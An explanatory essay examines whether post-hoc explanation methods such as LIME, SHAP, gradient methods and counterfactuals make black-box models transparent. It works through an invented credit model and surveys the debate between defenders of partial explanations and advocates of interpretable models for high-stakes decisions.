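# Can post-hoc explanations make a black-box model transparent? Explanations as a supplement to risk controls

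## Opaque models, explanations and transparency

A post-hoc explanation describes how a machine-learning model behaves, and a separate method produces it after the model is trained. Banks and hospitals use these explanations when a model is too complex for anyone to follow from input to output. Researchers and regulators disagree about whether such explanations make the model transparent, partly because people who ask why a model gave a certain output often want quite different things.

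When a bank refuses a mortgage application because its model predicts a high risk of default, the applicant wants to know what in her file drove the prediction and what she could change before she applies again. The bank's validator, who checks models independently of the team that builds them, has less use for a single file because he has to judge whether the patterns in the model make sense and whether the model suits its purpose. At a large American bank, he would follow the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which covers how banks control the models they rely on. The supervisor, who oversees the bank for a public authority, must decide whether the model's outputs are appropriate and hold the bank to account for them. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) remark in *Managing explanations* that a supervisor is unlikely to trust results that nobody can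 understand.

Jung and Bracke (2019), writing on the Bank of England's staff blog, sorted such questions into five types. A customer asks about one case. A manager asks what drives the predictions in general, or how a new model differs from an older and simpler one. A manager or a regulator may also ask how the model works underneath, and how it will behave under new conditions. Their example was a model of mortgage default estimated from data on 6 million UK mortgages. To find the general drivers, they averaged thousands of explanations of single cases, and the complex model turned out to have much the same drivers as a simple linear one. But when they plotted interest rates against predicted risk, the linear model gave a straight line and the complex model gave scattered dots, with no clear pattern to extend to interest rates outside the data. Knowing the general drivers therefore did not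 show how the complex model would behave under new conditions.

A *local* explanation covers one output, and a *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour across many inputs. Neither requires examining the model's inner workings. In *Machine learning explainability in finance*, the working paper behind the blog post, Bracke, Datta and colleagues (2019) examined only the mortgage model's inputs and outputs.

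### Where opacity comes from

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three reasons a model can be opaque to someone. A company or a state may keep the model secret. The person looking at it may lack the technical training to read it. Or the opacity may come from how machine-learning algorithms work and the scale at which they operate, in which case neither disclosure nor training will remove it.

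The last of these is easy to underrate because it arises even in quite small models. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, trained a neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from three facts about each student. The network had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, which gave it 941 weights. A statistician who had all 941 would struggle to explain from them why one student got a low prediction. Networks that analyse medical images can have millions of weights.

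Simple models can be opaque too, for Burrell's other two reasons. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, trains its credit models with logistic regression and gives interpretability as a reason for the choice. Logistic regression is one of the simplest statistical methods, but a borrower who cannot see the weights, or who does not know what a regression is, still cannot understand how the model works.

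Post-hoc explanations mainly address the opacity that comes from complexity. But many of the methods only require running the model, so a lender can provide explanations while keeping the model private. Wachter and colleagues consider this an advantage, since they see trade secrets as one of the obstacles to any legal right to an explanation. Whether it is an advantage depends on what the recipient needs to check.

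*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) borrows the philosopher Anders Søgaard's distinction between two kinds of opacity that complexity can cause. *Training opacity* means experts cannot say how the training data led to the model's parameters. *Inference opacity* means they cannot say why the model turns a given input into a given output. The applicant, the validator and the supervisor all face inference opacity, and most of the dispute over explanations concerns it. Here, a *black-box model* is one whose route from input to output people cannot follow, either because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret.

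### What transparency would be

Lipton treats transparency as the opposite of opacity. A transparent model is one whose workings can be understood to some degree, and Lipton finds three senses of transparency in the research literature.

The strictest sense of transparency is *simulatability*. A model is simulatable if a person could take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. A points-based scorecard with eight lines meets this standard. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type, so Lipton concludes that a very deep decision tree or a linear model with thousands of inputs may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

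*Decomposability* requires that every input, parameter and calculation in the model has a meaning a person can grasp. A node in a decision tree, for example, might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warns against relying too heavily on this property, because a weight that looks meaningful alone can change sign depending on which other inputs the modeller chose. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity.

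*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. For a linear model, one can prove that training will arrive at a single solution, even on unseen data. Lipton reported no such guarantee for deep networks. He added that humans are not transparent in any of the three senses.

Later writers use Lipton's terms with different meanings. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used taxonomy, nests the three senses, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Lipton treats them as separable, describing linear models that keep algorithmic transparency but lose either simulatability or decomposability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) cites Lipton for the same three terms but takes algorithmic transparency to mean that the mathematical process from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is a property of the finished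 model rather than of its training.

Researchers use "explainability" and "interpretability" even less consistently. Löfström, Hammar and Johansson (2022), in *A Meta Survey of Quality Evaluation Criteria in Explanation Methods*, found that some authors use the two words interchangeably and others firmly refuse to. They adopt a usage in which interpretability is a passive property of a model and explainability is an active one, something an explanation method does for a user. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a person can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. Lipton uses "interpretability" for the whole field, including post-hoc explanations.

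Regulators also disagree on what explainability means. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues collected several official definitions. US agencies define it as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs. The OECD's definition concerns whether people affected by a decision can understand how it was reached. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority defines it as the degree to which a person can understand a model's workings in non-technical terms. A bank could satisfy the OECD's definition with a clear letter to the applicant but fail to meet the US one.

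Because usage is this loose, it is safer to avoid both nouns where possible and to distinguish the model from descriptions of it. Here, a model has *transparency* if a competent person can follow how the model itself produces its outputs. This definition is close to Lipton's simulatability and does not cover the training procedure. An *interpretable model* is one simple enough in form for a person to follow directly, such as a short decision tree. A *post-hoc explanation* describes a model from outside, and its *faithfulness* is how closely the description matches what the model does.

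### How the explanations are made

Four families of method account for most of the dispute: LIME, SHAP, gradient methods and counterfactual explanations. An invented credit model shows how they work and how they differ. Suppose a lender computes an applicant's risk of default as

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 0.2 + 0.4\,x_1 x_2$$

where $x_1$ is 1 if the applicant has missed a payment and 0 if not, and $x_2$ is 1 if she has high debt and 0 if not. Anyone can read this model. The risk is 0.2 for everybody except applicants with both a missed payment and high debt, and for them it is 0.6. The refused applicant has both. Suppose also that half of all applicants have missed a payment, half have high debt, and neither fact makes the other more likely.

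Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) proposed **LIME** in *Why Should I Trust You?* It explains one prediction by fitting a simple model to the black box near that prediction.

1. Describe the input by parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of an image, and mark each part as present (1) or absent (0).
2. Make many altered copies of the input by removing parts at random.
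3. Run the black box on every copy and record its output.
4. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance $D$ from the original. The formula is $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where the user sets the width $\sigma$.
5. Fit a linear model to these weighted results and allow it only a handful of non-zero coefficients. Those coefficients are the explanation.

In Ribeiro and colleagues' illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as counting towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue as counting against it. This is a *feature attribution*, which gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The simple model that LIME fits to explain a prediction need not be linear. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), which surveys LIME's many variants, notes that a small decision tree can be used instead.

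If removing a fact means setting it to 0, the refused applicant has only four possible copies. The model returns 0.6 when both facts stay and 0.2 in the other three cases. If all four copies count equally, the best-fitting line gives each fact a coefficient of 0.2 and estimates the applicant's own risk at 0.5, slightly below the model's 0.6. If the width $\sigma$ is so narrow that the copy with both facts removed hardly counts, the coefficients approach 0.4 each and the line's estimate approaches 0.6. The two explanations differ only because $\sigma$ changed, since the lender's model is the same in both.

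SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, is based on the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the features are the players, and the payoff is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. The method starts from the average, with every feature unknown, then reveals the features one at a time and records how much each changes the expected prediction. The size of each change depends on which features were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages each feature's changes over every possible order.

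Write $F$ for the full set of features, $S$ for a set of features already revealed, and $v(S)$ for the expected prediction given only those. The contribution of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$.

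In the credit model, one applicant in four has both a missed payment and high debt, so the average risk is $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.25 = 0.3$. Half of the applicants with a missed payment also have high debt, so if the lender knows only about the missed payment, the expected risk is $0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.4$. The expected risk is also 0.4 if the lender knows only about the high debt, and it rises to 0.6 if the lender knows about both.

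| Order of revealing | Expected risk at each step | Missed payment | High debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payment, then high debt | 0.3 → 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| High debt, then missed payment | 0.3 → 0.4 → 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average of the two orders | | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Each fact receives 0.15, and together they account for the 0.3 difference in risk between the average applicant and this one. A clean payment record would lower this applicant's risk by 0.4, to 0.2, but if she reads "missed payment: +0.15", she could easily suppose that it would lower her risk by only 0.15. The arithmetic is correct, but it divides up her difference from the average applicant, and she cares about how much her own risk would change.

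Lundberg and Lee proved that, among attributions that add up in this way, only the Shapley values have three properties together. The contributions sum to the actual prediction (local accuracy). A missing feature gets an attribution of zero (missingness). If the model changes so that a feature's contribution increases or stays the same regardless of the other features, its attribution does not fall (consistency). LIME's usual settings can violate local accuracy, as in the example where the line gave 0.5 for a risk of 0.6.

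The uniqueness holds only after someone has decided what it means for a feature to be unknown, and there is more than one reasonable way to decide. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley-based explanation. An analyst can fill in unknown features with values from other applicants, regardless of the known features, or with values typical of people who share the known features. The two procedures are sure to agree only when the features are independent, as they are assumed to be in the invented model. Among real borrowers, missed payments and high debt probably go together. An analyst can also compare the applicant with one reference person instead of an average. If that person has no missed payment and low debt, the starting risk is 0.2, revealing either fact alone doesn't change it, and each fact is assigned 0.2 instead of 0.15.

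Shapley values are also hard to compute exactly, because the number of feature sets doubles with every added feature. A model with 20 features has more than a million sets, so in practice software estimates the values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) reviews the estimation strategies, which include sampling sets of features, running a weighted regression, and using shortcuts that suit one type of model. A bank's SHAP values are therefore usually approximations, and the quantity they approximate depends on a choice about how to handle missing features.

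**Gradients.** Neural networks allow a method that needs less computation, because the software that trains them can already compute the gradient, the rate at which the output changes in response to a tiny change in any input. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied this method to image classifiers. It used one backward pass through the network to compute the gradient of the score for a class, such as "dog", with respect to every pixel, and showed the result as a picture. This picture, called a *saliency map*, is bright where a small change in a pixel would most change the score.

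Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. Grad-CAM, a later method, instead uses feature maps, which are coarse grids that record where in the image the network has responded to some pattern. As *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to each feature map, usually in the last convolutional layer, and averages it over the map to get a single weight. It then adds up the maps in proportion to their weights, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the original image. This produces a blurry heatmap of the regions that counted towards the class.

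A gradient measures sensitivity at one point, so it can mislead where the model's response has levelled off. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a function of one input whose output climbs from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the output is 1, and only the input could have produced it. But the gradient there is zero, so a gradient-based explanation attributes none of the output to the input.

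Their remedy, *integrated gradients*, begins at a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, and moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, collecting gradients along the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The attributions then add up to the difference between the model's outputs at the input and at the baseline. In the credit model, if the formula also covers values between 0 and 1, the plain gradient at the refused applicant is 0.4 for each fact, which adds up to 0.8, more than her entire risk. Integrated gradients from a baseline applicant with neither fact are 0.2 each, which add up to 0.4, the difference in risk between the two applicants.

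This matches the SHAP result for the same reference person, but the agreement depends on the example. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed integrated gradients, consider a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first input, since it alone sets the result, while a Shapley calculation splits the credit equally. They call a preference for either answer somewhat subjective.

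Wachter and colleagues explain a decision with a counterfactual, a change to the input that would have changed the decision. It is usually the smallest such change that the search can find. This method does not assign credit to features. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and adds that £45,000 would have been enough. The applicant can use this explanation without knowing anything about the model.

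A computer finds such statements by turning training around. Training holds the data fixed and adjusts the model's weights. The search for a counterfactual holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input, looking for a new input $x'$ that solves

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x') - y'\bigr)^2 + d(x, x')$$

The first term moves the output towards the desired result $y'$, and the second keeps $x'$ close to the real applicant $x$. The program raises $\lambda$ in steps until the output is close enough to $y'$.

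The result depends heavily on the distance $d$. In the law-school example, one student had a grade average of 2.7, an entrance score of 18.3 and a predicted result well below the mean. With an ordinary squared distance, the nearest version of this student with an average prediction had an impossible grade average of 8.4 and an entrance score of 20.6. Grade averages span a much narrower range than entrance scores, so the search counted a very large change in grades as a small one. After Wachter and colleagues scaled each feature by its spread in the data, the suggestion became a grade average of 2.9 and an entrance score of 34.1. For general use, they recommend adding up the absolute changes, each divided by the feature's typical deviation from its median. This measure tends to change only a few features, which makes the explanation to the applicant shorter.

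If the lender in the invented case refuses anyone with a risk above 0.5, the refused applicant has two counterfactuals. Her risk would have been 0.2 if she had not missed a payment, and also 0.2 if her debt had been low. Both are true, and either is more useful to her than "0.15 and 0.15". But a lender that tells her only about the missed payment, which she cannot undo, leaves out the counterfactual she could act on. Wachter and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest giving people several different counterfactuals.

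### Description and mechanism

The credit model's mechanism fits on one line, but none of the four methods returned it. They returned coefficients, shares of a gap, rates of change, and statements about nearby applicants. All of these describe how the model behaves at or near one input, and most depend on a width, reference person or distance that the user chose. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no feature attribution is free of assumptions, and researchers have proved limits on what any such method can do.

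None of this matters for the credit model, since anyone who doubts an explanation can check the formula. With a large neural network, the applicant, the validator or the supervisor may never get more than the explanation. Lipton notes that post-hoc explanations may account for predictions without showing how the model works, much as people give reasons for their decisions without being able to observe how their brains made them. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that an explanation often cannot be completely faithful unless it is the complete description of the model itself, and they require LIME to be faithful only for inputs close to the one being explained. This raises the question of whether such explanations make a black-box model transparent, make it somewhat less opaque, or only make people feel better informed.

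There are four main positions. Hatherley and colleagues hold that an inexact explanation can still give its user a real, functional understanding of the model. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom they quote as a critic, argues that an explanation that completely matched the black box would make the black box unnecessary, so high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. A third position, for which Hatherley and colleagues cite Durán and Jongsma, is that evidence of reliable performance justifies relying on a model, so testing matters more than explanation. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues would let a bank use a model it can only partly explain if safeguards limit the risk, with explanations as one input to those safeguards.

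## The view that a partial explanation gives real understanding

People who defend post-hoc explanations mostly concede the main technical complaint, which is that a LIME line or a set of SHAP values does not reproduce the model's calculation, and a LIME line sometimes predicts a different output. Hatherley and colleagues respond to critics who reject the explanations for this reason, including Babic and colleagues, who wrote in *Science* in 2021 that such explanations give only "ersatz understanding", and Rudin, who argues that they must be wrong somewhere. Defenders argue that a doctor can learn a good deal about how a diagnostic model behaves without learning how it computes.

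Hatherley and colleagues call this functional understanding. They don't define it formally, but their main evidence for it is a 2021 study by Wang and Yin, which found that post-hoc explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would respond to a change in the input. A doctor who can do this has some causal knowledge of the model, so she can judge how much weight its output deserves and tell a patient what part it played in her decision. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2024), Speith, Crook and colleagues propose treating understanding as a set of human abilities. This suits the argument because researchers can test abilities, and a reader's feeling that she has understood is weak evidence that she has.

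Defenders of this view also point to the decisions doctors make with the help of models. In one experiment, radiologists working with an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when they saw saliency masks.

A doctor also has to justify acting on an output, and an explanation of that output is not enough to do so. Knowing which part of an X-ray led a model to report a tumour does not show that there is a tumour. Hatherley and colleagues would combine the explanation with what Theunissen and Browning call *institutional explanations*, which cover how the developers designed the system, what they did to avoid bias, and why anyone should trust the developers. A hospital can add information about the model's reliability, its training data and the unusual cases it handles badly. The doctor then has evidence about the system in general as well as about the particular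 output.

One of their footnotes raises a difficulty for this argument. They imagine a manager who says he is rejecting an infrastructure upgrade for lack of money, when in fact he fears that it would affect his own role. Lack of money is a good reason to reject the proposal, but a colleague who found the money would get the same answer. An explanation that makes an output look reasonable without tracking what the model responds to would mislead a patient or a loan applicant in the same way.

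Hatherley and colleagues think much of the pessimism rests on a mistaken assumption, the "silver bullet" thesis that the black-box problem is a single problem with a single solution. They borrow three ethical worries from Krishnan. A doctor may not be justified in accepting an output she cannot follow, she may fail to notice bias or spurious reasoning behind it, and she may have no rational way to settle a disagreement with the model. Hatherley and colleagues admit that explanations do not reliably expose spurious reasoning, but explanations may still help her decide when to overrule the model. To address the rest of the problem, they want thorough training for clinicians, close surveillance of systems already in use, and more research on the internal mechanisms of networks. This is sensible, but the standard is low, because an explanation meets it by helping at all, and they leave open how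 much explanations help.

### What becomes less opaque

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, points out that opacity can be a property of an AI system or of the situation of the people trying to learn about it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate program that describes the model without changing it, so it can improve only the people's situation.

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of transparency. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data.

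Any of these can occur without the others. An engineer who has all the weights of a small neural network can trace an image through every neuron and still not know what rule the network has learned. Cosmologists knew what two standard software packages were supposed to calculate, but researchers found coding errors only when they compared the packages' results. Reading the code won't reveal that a cosmic ray has flipped a bit in a balloon-borne telescope.

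On this scheme, LIME gives partial functional transparency for one decision. A doctor who reads LIME's explanation of the flu diagnosis learns roughly what the model responds to in similar patients. She does not learn its rule for other patients, how the network implements that rule, or whether the records it was trained on were sound. Creel thinks this partial transparency is worth having, but describes LIME as wrapping "an ersatz explanation around the true functioning of the program".

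Other methods can reduce other kinds of opacity. Google researchers took random noise and altered it step by step to bring it closer to what an image classifier recognised as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms and biceps attached. The researchers suspected that the training images never showed a dumbbell without an arm holding it, which the classifier's correct answers had not revealed. Creel counts this as a gain in run transparency.

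None of this makes the model itself transparent, but it does give "less opaque" a definite meaning, because one can ask what kind of knowledge someone has gained and for which inputs.

### Learning from models that are false

The most ambitious argument for partial explanations comes from the philosophy of science. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez argues that the field must explain what it means to understand a model before it can say what explanations are for. In a passage quoted by Hatherley and colleagues, he observes that scientific models and thought experiments help people understand things "despite being literally false representations of their objects". Explanations of black-box models might also help people understand those models without being literally true.

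Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends this view in detail against critics who point to two defects in explanations. An explanation computes a different function from the black box, and it is imperfectly faithful, so it sometimes gives different outputs. The critics assume that anything with both defects probably provides no significant understanding. Fleisher agrees that explanations have both defects but rejects the assumption, because well-regarded scientific models have them too.

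The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, and treats its molecules as if they did not interact. Real molecules do interact, and the law is inaccurate at high pressure, but a student who learns it still gains some understanding of gases. Fleisher's other example is a model of food sharing among vampire bats, which regurgitate blood for bats that have not fed. Biologists explain how such sharing could evolve by modelling it as a repeated game in which cooperation benefits the players over time. The model assumes an infinite population of bats that reproduce asexually. These assumptions are wildly false, but they remove complications that would otherwise hide the long-run benefit of sharing.

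Philosophers call deliberate distortions of this kind *idealisations*, and Fleisher argues that LIME produces them. Its straight line is simple enough to grasp. It sets some features to zero, or greys out parts of a picture, to indicate that they made no important difference. It also concentrates on small changes to the input, which a loan applicant is more likely to be able to make.

The argument establishes that a false model can give understanding, but not that any particular explanation does. Fleisher says that explanations should face the same tests as other scientific models, including how well they predict. Many current explanations may do badly on these tests, since LIME and SHAP sometimes pick out different features as the most important for the same decision. Some philosophers also think that a model's falsehoods are merely convenient, and that the understanding comes only from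 what the model gets right.

*SIDEs* (Sullivan, 2024) offers a way to tell good idealisations from bad ones, and starts with a bad one from a nitrogen pollution model that the Dutch health institute built in 2021. To save computation, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the modellers had to abandon the shortcut. Unlike the gas law, which ignores something that barely affects the result under ordinary conditions, the Dutch model distorted what people wanted to learn from it.

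One of Sullivan's tests makes this precise for black boxes. Take the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant, remove them from the input, and run the model again. If $b$ is the black box, $X$ is the full set of input features and $Y$ is any set of supposedly irrelevant ones, then the decision should not change:

$$b(X \setminus Y) = b(X)$$

An explanation of the invented lender's decision can fail this test. The lender refuses only applicants with both a missed payment and high debt. Suppose the user limits LIME to one non-zero coefficient, and the one it keeps is for the missed payment. The explanation then treats debt as irrelevant. But without the high debt, the risk would fall to 0.2 and the lender would approve the loan, so the explanation has left out a factor that decided the case. An explanation with non-zero coefficients for both the missed payment and the debt leaves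 out no deciding factor.

An explanation that passes this test can still mislead someone who uses it to answer a different question. From LIME's two equal coefficients of 0.2, the applicant can correctly conclude that both facts led to her refusal. But if she uses them to estimate how much paying off the debt would lower her risk, she will get only half the true figure, because a linear model leaves out the interaction between the two facts.

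Sullivan adds that the user has to know where the simplification lies. People who use the gas law generally know enough physics to see where it stops working. An applicant looking at two bars on a chart does not know that they come from a linear approximation of the model. Sullivan finds that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations are all prone to fail as idealisations, even though the black box itself generates the counterfactuals. Many counterfactuals are true, and choosing one involves a judgement about which changes are relevant.

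So the argument from idealisation holds as long as the user knows what has been simplified and the simplification does not bear on her question. Fleisher's own account is stricter where someone is owed a justification. If a lender says it refused an applicant because her income was too low, her income must have been the actual reason, even if a false explanation would be helpful.

### A case from diabetes research

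*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that explanations can yield scientific knowledge if researchers state the limits within which an explanation applies, remain aware of where it departs from the model, and test what it suggests against evidence. Oh calls this standard *bounded factivity*, meaning truth within acknowledged limits. Scientists can meet these conditions more easily than loan applicants can.

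The worked example is a study by Klein and colleagues of pancreatic tissue from people with and without type 2 diabetes. They trained models on tissue images stained with six markers and used several explanation methods to see what the models relied on. Researchers have traditionally focused on beta cells, which make insulin, but the best model relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerve structures. The explanations also highlighted fat cells near the islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells in the pancreas. Klein and colleagues then measured the distances between islets and fat cells in micrometres and found that, after adjusting for age, sex and body mass index, the islets were significantly closer to fat cells in patients with diabetes.

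This is a good result, but the measurements confirm only something about pancreases, not that the explanations described the model correctly. They did not have to confirm that for this purpose, because even an unfaithful explanation can suggest a hypothesis that turns out to be true. The refused applicant, however, is asking about the model, so no measurement of the outside world can make up for an explanation that gets the model wrong. Oh limits the argument to scientific uses of supervised learning, relies mainly on this one case, and acknowledges that bounded factivity still lacks measurable criteria.

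### Reasons given afterwards

*Does Explainability Require Transparency?* (Esposito, 2023) separates explanation from transparency. It draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that communication never transfers a thought from one mind to another and that each listener builds her own understanding from what the speaker offers. When people ask a colleague to explain a decision, they want a reformulation they can use, and they get no access to the colleague's neurons. Esposito thinks machines should be held to the same standard. An explanation succeeds if the recipient understands enough to respond, object or ask for more, even if the model remains opaque.

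This is a persuasive account of what people ordinarily mean by explaining, but it is too weak as a test of quality, because a recipient can respond fluently to a false explanation. Hatherley and colleagues cite an experiment in which "placebic" explanations, which carried no information, produced about as much self-reported trust as real ones. Esposito accepts that a successful explanation does not guarantee that anyone will use the model's results well.

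Zerilli and colleagues put forward a sharper version of the comparison with people in 2019. They argue that people often do not know what caused their decisions and supply plausible reasons afterwards. Since courts and hospitals already rely on human judgement, it would be a double standard to demand more of an algorithm. In an experiment on how people explain their choices, Johansson and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked why they had chosen it. Most failed to notice the switch and gave sincere reasons for a choice they had not made.

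Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, accepts these findings but notes that when participants chose again later, they tended to pick the face they had defended. In a related study, people received false feedback about their own views on a policy and explained views they had not expressed. The resulting change in their views was still there a week later, especially among those who had given reasons. Giving a reason seems to commit people to it, and others criticise them if they act inconsistently with it. A reason that misdescribes why someone made a choice can therefore come to predict their later choices fairly well.

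Peters imagines a system that relies on ethnicity to predict reoffending, while an explanation program cites age, because the two go together in the records. A human official who cited age would be under some pressure to decide by age the next time, but the program's explanation has no such effect on the model, which will continue to rely on ethnicity until a programmer notices. Peters worries that people expect explanations to influence machines in the same way, and trust them more than they should.

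Peters claims only that human decisions are *sometimes* more transparent for this reason, and in 2022 he knew of no study comparing how well the two kinds of explanation predict later decisions. His reply does not refute the case for functional understanding, which depends on whether people can predict the model. But it weakens the appeal to a double standard, since people accept one another's after-the-fact reasons partly because those reasons commit the person who gives them.

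Peters compares a single person with a single system and sets aside arrangements that combine the two. A lender could itself make the missing commitment. If it told applicants that debt was the reason for a refusal, its staff could check whether later decisions were consistent with that reason and correct the model or the explanation when they were not.

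## The view that high-stakes decisions need interpretable models

A model that is simple enough to read is its own explanation, so nobody has to question whether the explanation is faithful. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that courts, hospitals and lenders should therefore use interpretable models instead of trying to explain black boxes. The argument has five steps.

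1. An explanation of a black box is a separate, simpler model that reproduces most of the black box's behaviour.
2. If it reproduced all of that behaviour, it would equal the black box, and nobody would need the black box.
3. So a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs.
4. The user cannot tell which inputs those are. If one explanation in ten is wrong, she cannot trust the one in front of her, and so she cannot trust the black box either.
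5. An interpretable model avoids the problem, and it is often just as accurate when the data are structured, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age or income.

This argument works well against LIME, which fits a small model in place of the large one, but less well against a counterfactual, which does not copy the model. In the invented credit model, the refused applicant's risk would have been 0.2 if her debt had been low. That statement leaves out most of the formula, but it is true, and the lender can confirm it by running the model once. An explanation can be incomplete and still give a true answer to the question someone asked. On the defence from idealisation, even a false explanation may answer some questions correctly.

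Rudin therefore objects to counterfactuals for a different reason. The applicant needs the change that would reverse the refusal and is easiest for her to make, and the lender rarely knows which change that is.

The claim that users cannot tell where an explanation fails is also stronger for some failures than for others. A bank can run LIME's linear approximation and the original model on the same applicant and see whether the outputs agree. This check cannot show whether the two reach the same output for the same reasons, and here Rudin has a much stronger point. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history, which are both correlated with race in the data Rudin has studied. A simple model based on race could therefore match many of the predictions while completely misdescribing how the original model made them.

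Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary risk score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history. Rudin would call such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

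An auditor with full access to COMPAS could settle the matter by checking the inputs. Rudin suspects that the model is simple and is a black box only because its owner keeps it secret. The case is therefore a stronger argument against secrecy than against explaining complex models.

Two further objections hold even if the explanations are faithful. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information about each defendant, and if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error. The score also leaves out how serious the current charge is, and a judge who doesn't know this may assume it is included.

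Rudin's alternative is a list of three rules found by an algorithm called CORELS. The list predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. A judge can quickly see what the rules leave out, and their error rates were similar to those of COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida.

### Sincere reasons

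Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability "Bait and Switch"*, find three defects in explanations like those of LIME and SHAP. The explanations are not unique, they are not sincere because they do not give the reasons that produced the decision, and they are constructed after the decision has been made.

Their main example is an imaginary law school that selects students by admission test score and undergraduate grade average. On 150 invented applicants, a linear model makes nine mistakes and a small neural network makes six. The school uses the network. When a rejected applicant asks why, the school fits a straight line to the network's curved boundary between acceptance and rejection. The line is accurate for applicants with test scores around 165. For someone with a score of 175, the line puts the required grade average at about 3.0, but the network requires at least 3.4.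 An applicant who relied on the line could reapply and be rejected again.

LIME would fit a new line for that applicant. Babic and Cohen reply that this is worse, because two applicants who compare their explanations will find that the school gave them different formulas, neither of which accounts for both decisions. They liken the method to a court clerk who has to explain why a judge refused someone parole. The clerk notices that everyone who got parole that morning had earned a high-school equivalency diploma in prison, and gives the person's lack of one as the reason.

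The comparison is unfair to LIME in one respect, because the clerk only looks for a pattern in decisions the judge has already made, whereas LIME changes the inputs and runs the model again. A clerk working like LIME could give the prisoner a diploma and ask the judge to decide again. A curved boundary also has different slopes in different places, so two different lines can both describe it accurately. Having more than one possible explanation is a bigger problem when the same applicant could receive either of two, as in the credit example, where LIME's coefficients depended on the width. Babic and Cohen point out that mathematics alone cannot settle such choices.

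The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has argued that a bank owes a refused applicant a legitimate justification, such as a low credit score, but that this need not be the real reason for the algorithm's decision. Babic and Cohen reply with an example of two pilots flying one behind the other. If the leader slows down because of cloud but says that the gap between the planes had grown too wide, the follower will misjudge what the leader will do at the next cloud, and the planes may collide. Either reason would have justified slowing down, but only the real one helps the follower plan. Likewise, a loan applicant who intends to apply again needs the real reason for the refusal.

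Proponents also answer the charge that they hold algorithms to a stricter standard than judges. Judges often cannot know their own motives, so it would be pointless for the law to require them to disclose those motives. The actual reasons for an interpretable model's output can be known, so this excuse does not apply to algorithms.

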